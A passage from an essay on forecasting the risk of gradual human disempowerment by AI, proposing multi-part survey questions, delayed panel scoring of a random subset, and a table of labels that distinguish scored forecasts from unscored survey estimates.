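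Titotal's remedy is to ask several questions instead of one. The organiser would first ask for the probability of disempowerment and leave that answer unscored. The organiser would then ask what share of a future panel will say it has happened, which can be scored, and what share would say so if it really had. These questions can identify forecasters who think disempowerment is likely but expect few people to notice, which is important information that a single question would miss.

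It would also help if the panel gave its verdict early, while its members still remember how things worked before. The organiser needn't pay for a verdict on every question. As Lehmann explains, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer, so a panel in 2035 could judge a random tenth of the questions. Its verdicts would still be opinions, but forecasters would have a reason to take every question seriously.

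### Labels for unscored numbers

In a chart or a briefing, a 5% from an unscored survey looks the same as a 5% from forecasters with a long record. Karger and colleagues (2022) call objective measures of accuracy the "gold standard" and intersubjective ones a "silver standard". They advise treating the silver standard warily until it is shown to be useful, for instance by reducing random variation in the estimates or by predicting objective indicators. To distinguish the two kinds of estimate, a briefing would need labels more specific than "gold" and "silver".

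| Kind of number | What the label should include | What it should not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecast | How many of the forecasters' earlier questions have resolved, over what period, and how well they did | That skill on short questions carries over to long ones |
| Reciprocal forecast | Who the other team was, and how far apart the medians were | That agreement is accuracy |
| Truth-serum answer | What respondents knew about the scoring | That an honest answer is a correct one |
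| Predicted share of a panel | "Expected share of panelists", with the date of the vote | That the share is a probability |
| Unscored estimate | The exact wording, who replied, the response rate, and the results of any other wording | That the respondents have a record on such questions |

The last row matters most for gradual disempowerment, because most of the available numbers are of that kind. The AI Impacts result, for example, could appear in a briefing as "5% to 10%, depending on the wording; extinction and disempowerment combined; AI researchers, 15% response rate; unscored". This wording is clumsy, but a minister who reads it won't mistake the figure for a forecast of human extinction alone, or assume that anyone has checked the respondents' predictions on such a subject.
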